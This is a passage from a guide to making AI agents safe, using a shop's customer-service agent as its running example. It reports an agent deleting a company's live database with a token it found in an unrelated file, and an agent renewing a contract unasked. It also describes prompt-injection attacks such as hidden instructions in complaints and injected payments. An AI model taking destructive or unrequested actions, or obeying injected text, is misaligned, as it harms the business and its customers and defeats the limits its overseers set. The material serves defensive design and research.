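Many organisations instead multiply impact by likelihood, although the scores only rank impacts and likelihoods. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. At the shop, a change of bank details scores 4 × 2 = 8 and a refund scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the change looks a third riskier. But if each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase, a mistake with bank details costs 100 times as much as a mistaken refund and happens a tenth as often, so its expected cost is 10 times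 as high. On scales like these, the shop should add the scores. Writing down rough sums of money and frequencies would be simpler still.

Even a correct average doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 million claim has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000 a year. The shop could budget for the yearly loss, but the claim would put it out of business.

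Likelihood scores are often guesses. Khoo and colleagues give Vibe Coder's deletion of data a likelihood of 4 out of 5, while describing such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". Another assessor could read the same description and choose 2. The risk would then fall below the minimum of 3 and need no specific controls.

The chance of a failure also depends on the period considered. At 1,000 requests a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per request has about a 31 per cent chance of happening at least once in a year. Even if the shop tests 1,000 independent requests without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, or three a day. Past frequency is an even worse guide for attacks, because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again. The safest assumption is that someone will try anything profitable that a stranger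 can trigger.

People also have reasons to choose low scores. A team with a launch date would rather take MSD's lightweight route than wait for its enterprise architects, and the people who know an agent best usually want to launch it. Khoo and colleagues propose that developers declare their system's capabilities and risks on a form and a central governance team validate and audit the answers. The shop is too small for such a team, but it can have someone outside the project score the actions independently, then discuss any large differences. Recording the reason for each score would also make the scores easier to correct once the agent has been running for a while.

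The most important remedy is a veto that stops the agent from acting alone whenever an action could cause severe, irreversible harm, however unlikely that harm seems. Dayos's Tier 3 works much like this. The veto must be limited to severe harm, because IMDA counts sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions that may require approval. Without that limit, the shop would have to approve every email, and the people approving them would soon stop reading them.

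### How risky agents' actions are in practice

The best available data suggest that most agent actions are fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify each call from the surrounding text. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73 per cent is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

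The 0.8 per cent still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it would be a poor estimate for the shop. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times before it does anything final. The shop's agent ends every request by emailing the customer, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action. Even if each request used all eight calls, at least 12.5 per cent of the shop's calls would be irreversible.

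Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2. The trading score seems low for an agent that can lose someone's money, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions and warns that a low average can hide the riskiest uses. It also had to examine each call in isolation, so it could not measure how often individually harmless calls add up to a harmful sequence.

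People seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also give them more complex work. Complexity is one of IMDA's likelihood factors, so there is less oversight where errors are more likely.

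Agents are also getting more tools that change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 publicly available tools and tracked downloads for about a quarter of them. Tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Most supported work with medium stakes, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Downloads don't measure use directly, since a developer may try a tool once and then abandon it. Stein inferred the stakes from surveys of how much decisions matter in the occupation each tool supports, which is weak evidence about any particular use.

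### Whether agents should do risky work at all

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because they consider security practices, evaluation methods and standards immature. Small differences in wording can change the results of existing evaluations, which also capture only part of real conditions, and the agencies say this makes reliable validation nearly impossible. Until that improves, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value.

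Singapore accepts riskier uses if the safeguards match the risk. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI* describes this as a balanced approach that leaves room for innovation. The expected benefits include automating repetitive tasks, such as those in customer service, so that employees can do more valuable work.

In July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a proposed framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for agents that may initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. It covers what an agent is authorized to do, when a person must review an action before it happens, and what records to keep. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework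 is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

The two sides are closer than their headline positions suggest. IMDA advises against using unmodified OpenClaw in critical settings, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The six agencies recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. They also recommend classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would be largely unnecessary if every agent did only harmless work.

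Singapore and the agencies still disagree about how far to trust safeguards. The agencies have good evidence for their caution, including the adaptive attacks that beat most of the published defences against prompt injection. But those defences try to stop a model from obeying malicious text, and limits enforced outside the model don't depend on the model resisting it. Singapore's approach therefore seems reasonable where an organisation can enforce such limits and someone independent checks the scores. An organisation that would have to rely on the model's good behaviour should follow the agencies.

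The agencies' rule also works better when an organisation applies it to individual actions instead of whole agents. The shop's agent fails it as a whole, and so would changing bank details, but answering questions about delivery times would pass. The $30 refund is harder to judge, and whether it counts as low-risk depends mainly on which actions the payment system blocks.

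## Restricting tools, data and permissions

It is safer for the shop to start with an agent that can do nothing and add what it needs. Taking away whatever looks dangerous would only deal with the dangers someone thinks of.

### Building up from no access

Someone at the shop writes down a reason for each tool before adding it. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need a broad web search tool, especially if it already has current documentation. The shop keeps the parcel-tracking tool because customers ask where their parcels are. It removes the permissions to edit addresses and cancel orders, which came with access to customer records, because no task on its list requires them.

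By default, an agent gets only read access, and write access needs a separate justification. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and describes how teams can lose that separation. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants more write access than the fixes require, and nobody reviews the permissions afterwards.

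The shop then limits each remaining tool by record, field, amount, recipient and time. To judge a claim about a broken mug, the agent needs the order, the price and the delivery status, but not the customer's date of birth. Time limits need software to enforce them. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

Developers can often split one broad agent into several narrow ones. If published information can answer 795 of the day's 1,000 requests, the shop can send those to an agent that cannot see customer records, and leave the rest to a claims agent. A customer might trick a language model that sorts the requests, but would only reach the claims agent, whose own limits still apply. Splitting has a little experimental support. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of permission checks for agents, tested a coordinator with six specialist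 agents. Even without the checks, attacks succeeded slightly less often against this group than against single agents, though the group also completed slightly fewer tasks.

Where the task allows, software can also fix the order of the steps. For a claim, the steps might be to look up the order, check the delivery, request the refund and reply. The model still interprets the complaint and drafts the reply, but it no longer chooses the next step. Five tools and eight calls allowed 390,625 sequences, while a fixed four-step procedure that can stop early allows four. However, the procedure can't help a customer who received the wrong item, so an employee has to handle that case.

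### How an enforced limit works

When the model proposes a tool call, a checker compares the tool's name and the details of the call with a written policy, then runs the call or blocks it. The checker is ordinary software outside the model. In Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the checker blocks any call that no rule covers. The model receives an error message with the reason and can try something else, so a blocked call doesn't necessarily end the task.

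The shop's policy might look like this, where a ticket is the file that the shop's software opens for each request:

```
refuse every call unless a rule below permits it

look_up_record(customer, fields):
    allow if ticket is open
         and customer = ticket.customer
         and fields are within {orders, prices, delivery status}

track_parcel(order):
    allow if ticket is open
         and order belongs to ticket.customer

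refund(order, amount):
    ask an employee if ticket is open
         and order belongs to ticket.customer
         and order has no earlier refund
         and amount <= price paid
         and amount <= $50

reply(text):
    allow if ticket is open
    send only to the address on file for ticket.customer

save_note(kind, value):
    allow if ticket is open
         and kind and value are on the shop's fixed list
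    file only under ticket.customer
```

Suppose customer 7731 sends a complaint with hidden instructions to fetch the record of customer 18204. The model follows them and proposes the lookup. The checker compares the two customer numbers and blocks the lookup because they differ. The wording of the hidden text can't affect this check because the checker doesn't read it.

At 1,000 requests in 10 hours, the shop opens about 50 tickets in half an hour. If tickets close promptly, even an attacker who controlled everything the model wrote for those 30 minutes could reach only about 50 records, rather than 200,000. An attacker who just sends in a complaint can reach only their own record.

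All of this depends on the source of `ticket.customer`, which the shop should take from a login. If the software took it from the text of an email, or from a sender's address that anyone can forge, an attacker could claim to be customer 18204. The checker in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies a similar principle. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. If an agent picks up a false statement that a user approved a transfer, it cannot use that statement as proof. A real approval covers one attempt, and a retry needs a new one.

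The reply tool has no recipient field. Software fills in the address, which is simpler than letting the model choose one and then checking it. Strictly, the agent still has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, but it can no longer send one customer another customer's data, provided each ticket starts a new conversation. Otherwise an earlier customer's record may still be in the model's context when it writes the next reply. Limiting notes to a fixed list of preferences matters for the same reason, because the agent then can't store a false note that broken crockery needs no photo.

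Every call must also pass through the checker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical requirements that such a mechanism, known in security engineering as a reference monitor, must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. If the shop's agent also held a database password or could run its own code, it could bypass the policy. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means that the database rejects the lookup and the payment system rejects the refund.

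In a larger organisation, several policies may apply to the same call. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent do only what its role, tool, data, budget and approval limits all permit, so adding a policy can narrow the agent's rights but never widen them. The system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that broke policy, while agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks.

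### Prompt instructions, fixed rules and judgement

Yu and colleagues compared telling a model the rules with enforcing them. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3 per cent of the airline agent's attempts to change something violated the policy, as did 30.8 per cent of the retail agent's. With an enforced check on each tool call, the shares fell to 2.6 and 6.9 per cent. The airline agent also completed its tasks more consistently over repeated trials.

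The baseline probably exaggerates how badly the best models behave. Both agents ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. The 66.3 per cent figure also drops to 36.8 per cent under a looser reading of the airline's rule on customer confirmation. But a shop could hardly accept an agent that ignored a rule even a tenth as often.

Software enforces a faulty rule as strictly as a correct one. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the policies into draft rules, then repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the airline drafts and 13 per cent of the retail drafts because they could not work as written. One retail draft blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified. In a telecoms test, a clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule instead blocked payment requests whenever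 a bill was overdue, and would have refused 47 of 49 requests made in successful conversations.

Replaying the rules over recorded conversations revealed the telecoms error before the rules were used. The shop could likewise test its refund policy on last month's requests, which its employees handled. If the policy would have refused many refunds that were plainly right, it needs revising.

Fixed rules can't prevent some harms. The policy controls who receives a reply but not what it says, and a reply to the right customer can still insult them or promise money that the shop doesn't owe. No list of forbidden words would catch every such email. A second model that reads the drafts can help, but OpenAI calls such checks advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

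According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), persistent attackers eventually get past a model-based filter, but a sound fixed check limits them to what the policy permits, however often they try. So the shop should use fixed rules for money and records, and a model for wording. It should still put the $50 cap in the prompt so that the agent wastes fewer calls.

### What enforcement achieves under attack, and what it costs

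Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, office and Slack tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the text that tools return. They count how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

In Progent, a language model drafts a new policy for each task from the user's request, before any outside text can influence the draft, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each update would allow any tool call that the old policy refused. If so, someone has to approve the update; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In their main test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every update that needed approval, and attack success still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. With a person reviewing the policies, it fell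 to zero.

Yu and colleagues later ran Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma 4 and compared it with their own system, NOMOS, which turns a company's policy document into fixed rules:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the limits | Tasks completed, without and with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, all AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
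| Progent, banking tasks, Gemma 4 (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks, Gemma 4 (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The comparison comes from the makers of one of the systems and covers only 16 banking tasks, too few to show that NOMOS completes such tasks more often. The reasons for Progent's failures are more informative. Most failures involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the account to pay, so a policy drawn from the request couldn't restrict the recipient. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This rule stopped the attacks, but it also blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

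A similar rule reduced task completion far more on the Slack tasks. When Yu and colleagues limited the agent to targets the user had named, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 attempts to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. They trace almost all of the drop in completion under their rules to tasks in which the agent must act on something it discovers by reading. The shop should see a much smaller drop, because it can check an order number in a customer's email against its own database.

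More recent work suggests that writing the policy is harder than enforcing it. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent that cannot generate a forbidden call. With ideal policies, no attack from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded, though the agent completed moderately fewer tasks on three of the four task sets. When a language model chose the policies, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded in about 10 per cent of the banking scenarios. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* likewise attributes the loss of usefulness mainly to incomplete policies. Better models haven't removed that loss. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured usefulness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

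Few of these systems have faced the kind of adaptive attack that broke most of the published filters. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack tailored to its defences succeeded no more often, at 2.6 per cent. Because they used one handwritten attack on a weak model, they say the result is consistent with enforcement being harder to beat but doesn't establish it. That caution seems right, since the argument for enforced limits is strong but there is still little evidence of how they hold up against determined attackers.

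### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the CaMeL design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts items such as a date or an amount. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks that record against a policy before each call.

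The record is necessary because separating the models protects only the choice of steps. An attacker who can't add a payment to the plan might still change the account number in a payment the plan already includes.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to prevent. Narisetty and colleagues note that it also used nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost. Yu and colleagues report that the share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

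The design doesn't work for some tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner that never sees untrusted data can't plan a task whose steps are written in that data. For example, it can't plan the steps when a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests.

CaMeL and Progent both trust the person who makes the request, but the shop's requests come from strangers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) makes the related point that no single customer's wishes should determine what a customer-service agent may do. The shop can solve this problem by writing the plan itself, as a fixed procedure for claims. A model without tools then reads each email and fills in a form with the order number, the problem and the remedy the customer wants. A dishonest customer can still get false details into the form but can't add a step to the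 procedure.

Messages from other agents need the same treatment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines cases in which tool outputs carry injected text to both a database agent and the agent coordinating it, so CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in both places. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a later variant that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. More simply, the shop could require the courier's agent to choose from a fixed list, such as "in transit", "delivered" and "lost", which would leave it nowhere to put an instruction.

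Tracking data reduces usefulness more in long tasks, because a restriction on one piece of data spreads to everything derived from it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls shared among five agents, with 500 random examples of each length. One tool in each task handled sensitive data. Longer tasks lost more usefulness, and how fast the loss grew depended on how the agents were connected. The simulation used no real model, so it is weak evidence of the size of the loss in practice, but it supports using short procedures like the one for claims.

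### What commercial agents let users control

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They looked for rules that take users little effort, have a formal basis and are enforced deterministically, meaning the same call always gets the same answer. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three, although 12 had deterministic enforcement. All three were nearly absent from the commercial products.

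However, four of the five products did stop and ask the user at least some of the time, which Michael and Roesner count as a form of deterministic enforcement. To avoid constant questions, the products usually let a model decide on the user's behalf. Claude created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely. Codex was more transparent because its automatic reviewer had a visible setting and was off by default.

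Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed users to alter or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial products did. Claude Cowork was an exception, as the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder permanently.

The survey covers five products from two companies, which were tested from the outside and may have changed since. It looks at the controls that users get, not what a company can build around its own agent. If the shop buys a ready-made agent that can't restrict lookups to one customer, the shop can enforce that rule in its own database, where it applies to any vendor's agent.

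### Narrow agents in working companies

Three of IMDA's published case studies show companies limiting different things, but none reports how often the limits failed or interfered with the agents' work.

OCBC gives each agent that works on its wealth memos one narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and the agent runs only when a predefined workflow triggers it. The agents cannot act on their conclusions, but a wrong figure can still mislead the people who review the memo.

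Terminal 3, a data-privacy company based in Hong Kong, limits what its payroll agent can see. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that runs the sensitive calculations. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons why an item needs attention, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal salaries. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits and the maximum total transfer. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

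That protects salaries better than asking an agent to keep them secret, but the protected software and whoever sets the terms must be trusted instead. The maximum transfer is base salaries plus a margin. If salaries came to $100,000 and the margin was 10 per cent, the agent could still overpay by $10,000 without exceeding the limit.

MSD keeps vendors' agents inside their own products, which prevents dangerous combinations of access across email, files and other systems. The drawback is that someone has to carry work from one product to the next or get an exception approved. An agent can also still do harm inside its own product, which may hold plenty of sensitive data.

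### When the permissions don't fit the task

The main objection to fixed permissions is that no single set suits every task. Shi and colleagues write that a policy loose enough for all tasks is "too broad to block attacks", while a policy made for one task is too narrow for the others. The shop has already had this problem with gifts. The person complaining isn't the person who paid, so the rule that protects 200,000 customers also prevents the agent from finding the order.

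A fixed rule can still be flexible. The shop's lookup rule stays the same even though the customer it refers to changes with every ticket. For gifts, the shop could print a code on the packing slip and add a rule that lets the agent use the code to see the item and the delivery date, but not the buyer's name or address. No model has to write a new policy for each request, and an employee can test the rule before launch.

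When an agent needs extra rights for an unusual case, those rights should be temporary. Microsoft recommends giving the agent a minimal permanent role and adding rights only for as long as the work requires them. For example, an employee might let the agent see a second customer's order until the ticket closes. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones and advises reassessing the task after each approved expansion of the agent's rights.

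In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of Progent's policy updates needed approval. If the shop's agent proposed one update per request and the same share needed approval, employees would have to make 60 decisions a day, which would take three hours at three minutes each. Letting a model decide would save that time, but attackers could manipulate the model.

OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push people towards less governed tools. A shop employee who can't get the agent to handle a gift might paste the customer's details into a personal chatbot, where none of the shop's rules apply. When a rule blocks a call, the employee should therefore see which rule it was and how to request an exception.

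Even when an agent's permissions fit its task exactly, it can do harm without exceeding them. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep its work going. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. Attackers can also exploit permitted actions. Yu and colleagues found that in 8 of 288 attacks, the banking agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that use only permitted actions, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

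One response is *least agency*, which extends least privilege from what an agent can access to how much it may decide. The invoice agent could pay approved invoices but would have to refer any new commitment to a person. OCBC applies much the same idea to its agents, which can't start work on their own. Least agency is a good rule for rare and costly decisions, but each decision a company takes away from an agent makes it more like ordinary software, which at some point would be cheaper.

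Least agency doesn't protect the shop from a customer who lies about a broken mug. The order is real, the amount is under $50 and the money goes back to the right card, so the refund satisfies every rule. If a tenth of the shop's 200 daily refunds were false, the shop would lose about $600 a day even though the agent made no forbidden calls. The shop could ask for photos or look for customers who claim unusually often, but some false claims would still get through, so it also needs a cap on how much the agent can refund in a day.

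## Containing errors and making actions reversible

A daily cap limits total losses from lies, mistakes and attacks, including ones that nobody at the shop has thought of, but it can't separate false claims from true ones. To set the cap sensibly, the shop has to work out how much the agent could lose before someone stops it.

### The most the agent can lose

The answer depends on how fast the agent can act, how much each action can cost and how long it goes on:

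```
largest loss = actions per minute × largest loss per action × minutes to stop,
               or the total cap, if that is lower
```

Suppose the shop sets no limits. Its payment system can handle 60 refunds a minute of up to $10,000 each, and the duty manager takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and switch refunds off. The agent could pay out 60 × $10,000 × 30, or $18 million. The shop doesn't have that much money, so in practice the loss would end when its account was empty.

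Suppose that after a successful trial period, the shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. The payment system allows at most 40 refunds an hour and $8,000 a day. In 30 minutes the agent can pay 20 refunds, for a maximum loss of $2,000. If nobody notices all day, 10 hours at that rate would come to $40,000, but the daily cap stops the agent at $8,000. Since the cap resets every morning, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week could still cost $56,000.

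These limits leave room for normal business, since the agent can work at twice its normal pace and pay out up to $8,000 a day, compared with its usual $6,000. If the courier's agent wrongly reported 100 parcels as lost on an otherwise ordinary day, the cap would block the last $1,000 of the $3,000 in mistaken refunds. Reaching the cap would also alert the manager to a possible problem.

The time to stop the agent runs from the first bad refund, not from the first complaint about it. An off switch that works in five seconds therefore makes little difference if the shop takes all afternoon to notice the problem.

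The $2,000 figure is correct only if the payment system spaces refunds out, allowing at most one every 90 seconds. If the system instead uses an hourly counter that resets on the hour, the agent could pay 40 refunds at 10:59 and another 40 at 11:00, using up the whole $8,000 in about two minutes.

A more expensive mistake is to give each copy of the agent its own cap. If the shop runs ten copies before Christmas, each with a limit of $8,000 a day, together they can lose $80,000 a day, even though each copy's settings look right. The shop needs a single counter in the payment system for all ten. The system also has to reserve each amount before paying it. Otherwise, all ten copies could check the counter at the same moment, see that $7,900 has been spent and each pay another $100, for a total of $8,900.

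Caps delay some valid refunds and take up staff time. A customer who is owed $180 for a broken tea set has to wait for an employee, even if the claim is obvious. If ten refunds a day are above $100 and each takes three minutes to check, staff spend half an hour a day checking them. A bad batch of mugs could also produce enough honest claims to use up the cap by lunchtime. The agent should then put further refunds in a queue for staff and go on answering questions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this graceful degradation, which means that a system keeps partly working when some of its functions fail.

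Caps work best on harm that adds up from many small actions, but they don't help when a single action is ruinous, such as deleting the whole customer database. The shop has to prevent the agent from taking such an action or make sure that someone can undo it.

### Isolated environments

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what software errors can affect. Sandboxes vary widely in how much protection they provide. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scoring system published in March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host machine, use of computing resources, files, network connections, credentials, permitted actions and logs.

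Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. At 1, the program inside can ignore the restriction. At 3, the operating system's kernel enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it applies. Separate scores are useful because an agent may have tightly restricted file access but unrestricted network access.

The shop could run its agent on a separate machine that holds no other files and can connect only to the model, the customer database, the payment system, the mail server and the courier. If an injected instruction told the agent to upload records to an attacker's website, the connection would be blocked. Data can still leave through a permitted address such as the mail server, so the shop also fixes the recipient of each reply. A coding agent is harder to contain this way, because it may need access to a code-sharing site where anyone can open an account and receive files.

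Testing requires a separate environment with invented customers, a dummy payment system and a mail server that delivers nothing. A test environment with internet access is not contained. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access and a small number of runs led to action against real people.

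The test environment shouldn't contain credentials for the live system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that an organisation can quickly revoke. It covers tests of agents' cyber skills, but short-lived credentials make sense in live systems too. If a password expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file a week later can't use it.

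### Undoing an action and compensating for it

Undoing an action means restoring things to how they were. If the shop deletes a false note from the agent's memory, the next conversation will run as if the note had never existed. Once someone has read a mistaken email, the shop can only *compensate*, which means making up for some of the harm with a further action, such as apologising or offering a voucher. If an agent signs a contract, the company may have to pay the other side to end it.

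Compensation costs money, often needs someone else's agreement and rarely repairs everything. So for actions that nobody can undo, most of the protection has to come before they take effect:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Save a note to memory | Accept only items on a fixed list | Undo: delete the note |
| Delete records | Hide them, and erase them only after a delay | Undo: restore them from a backup |
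| Pay a refund | Hold it in a queue for an hour | Compensate: ask for the money back, which the customer may refuse |
| Email a customer | Hold it for ten minutes | Compensate: apologise |
| Sign a contract | Let the agent prepare a draft for a person to sign | Compensate: negotiate a way out |

Delaying an agent's actions gives the shop time to stop them before they take effect. If the shop holds every refund for an hour and stops the agent after 30 minutes, all 20 refunds are still in the queue and the shop loses nothing. This works only if the off switch also freezes the queue, since otherwise the refunds will still go out. A delay also helps little if nobody checks the queue. On a day when the fault goes unnoticed, the shop would still lose the full $8,000, an hour later.

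Holding each email for ten minutes would keep about 17 messages waiting at any moment. Customers would hardly notice the delay, and an automatic check could pause the queue if, say, dozens of replies suddenly contained the same link.

Previews and staged changes let people see what an action will do before it happens. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes how this works at Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases. Railway collects proposed changes, such as adding a service or removing a database, and shows how they differ from the current set-up. A user can discard individual changes, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys the rest. In any such system, the software should carry out exactly the changes the person saw, because a preview offers no protection if an agent can edit the list after approval.

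Backups allow a company to recover from a deletion, but restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day's work. *Point-in-time recovery* avoids most of that loss by restoring a database to a chosen moment, such as a minute before the mistake. Railway added it for one common type of database in May 2026.

Restoring a database doesn't change anything outside it. Suppose a shop's AI agent deletes the wrong records, and the shop discovers this five hours later and restores the database to its earlier state. The restore would also erase the record of about 100 refunds that the bank has already paid, and the agent might pay them again. The shop therefore has to compare the restored records with the bank's before it turns the agent back on.

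The six agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent itself, so an organisation can return to one that behaved well. That would help if new instructions made the shop's agent refund too much, but it wouldn't recover the refunds already paid.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database with a single command. Car-rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

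The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the test copy of PocketOS's system, when it found that a credential didn't match. Crane, quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, said it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage space that holds a database.

To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that software uses as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a blog post that quotes Crane at length, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Crane said the team would never have stored it there had they known that.

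The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, which other software uses to send commands to Railway. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the live volume immediately, without a confirmation step. Crane says it all took nine seconds.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and may produce a plausible story. This account does show that the rules were in the instructions and did not prevent the deletion.

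The backups seemed to have gone too. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and gu-log quotes Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes them. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

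Many early reports treated the loss as permanent, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing that it had, and Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer. The post doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

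Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unrestricted rights. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging, but that this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

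Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but Crane still has a point, because those tokens lacked a restriction on the type of action. In September 2026, the Railway user 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that a token limited to one project can create and delete volumes but not rename them. A token for the live project would therefore probably have allowed the same deletion, even if PocketOS had wanted it only for web domains.

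### What would have stopped it

PocketOS or Railway could have interrupted this sequence at several points:

| What happened | Limit that would have helped | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A credential failed in staging | End the task and alert a person | No deletion |
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Give the agent only the files for its task, with no stored tokens | No deletion |
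| The token covered the whole account | Use a token that works only in staging or only on web domains | Railway refuses the request |
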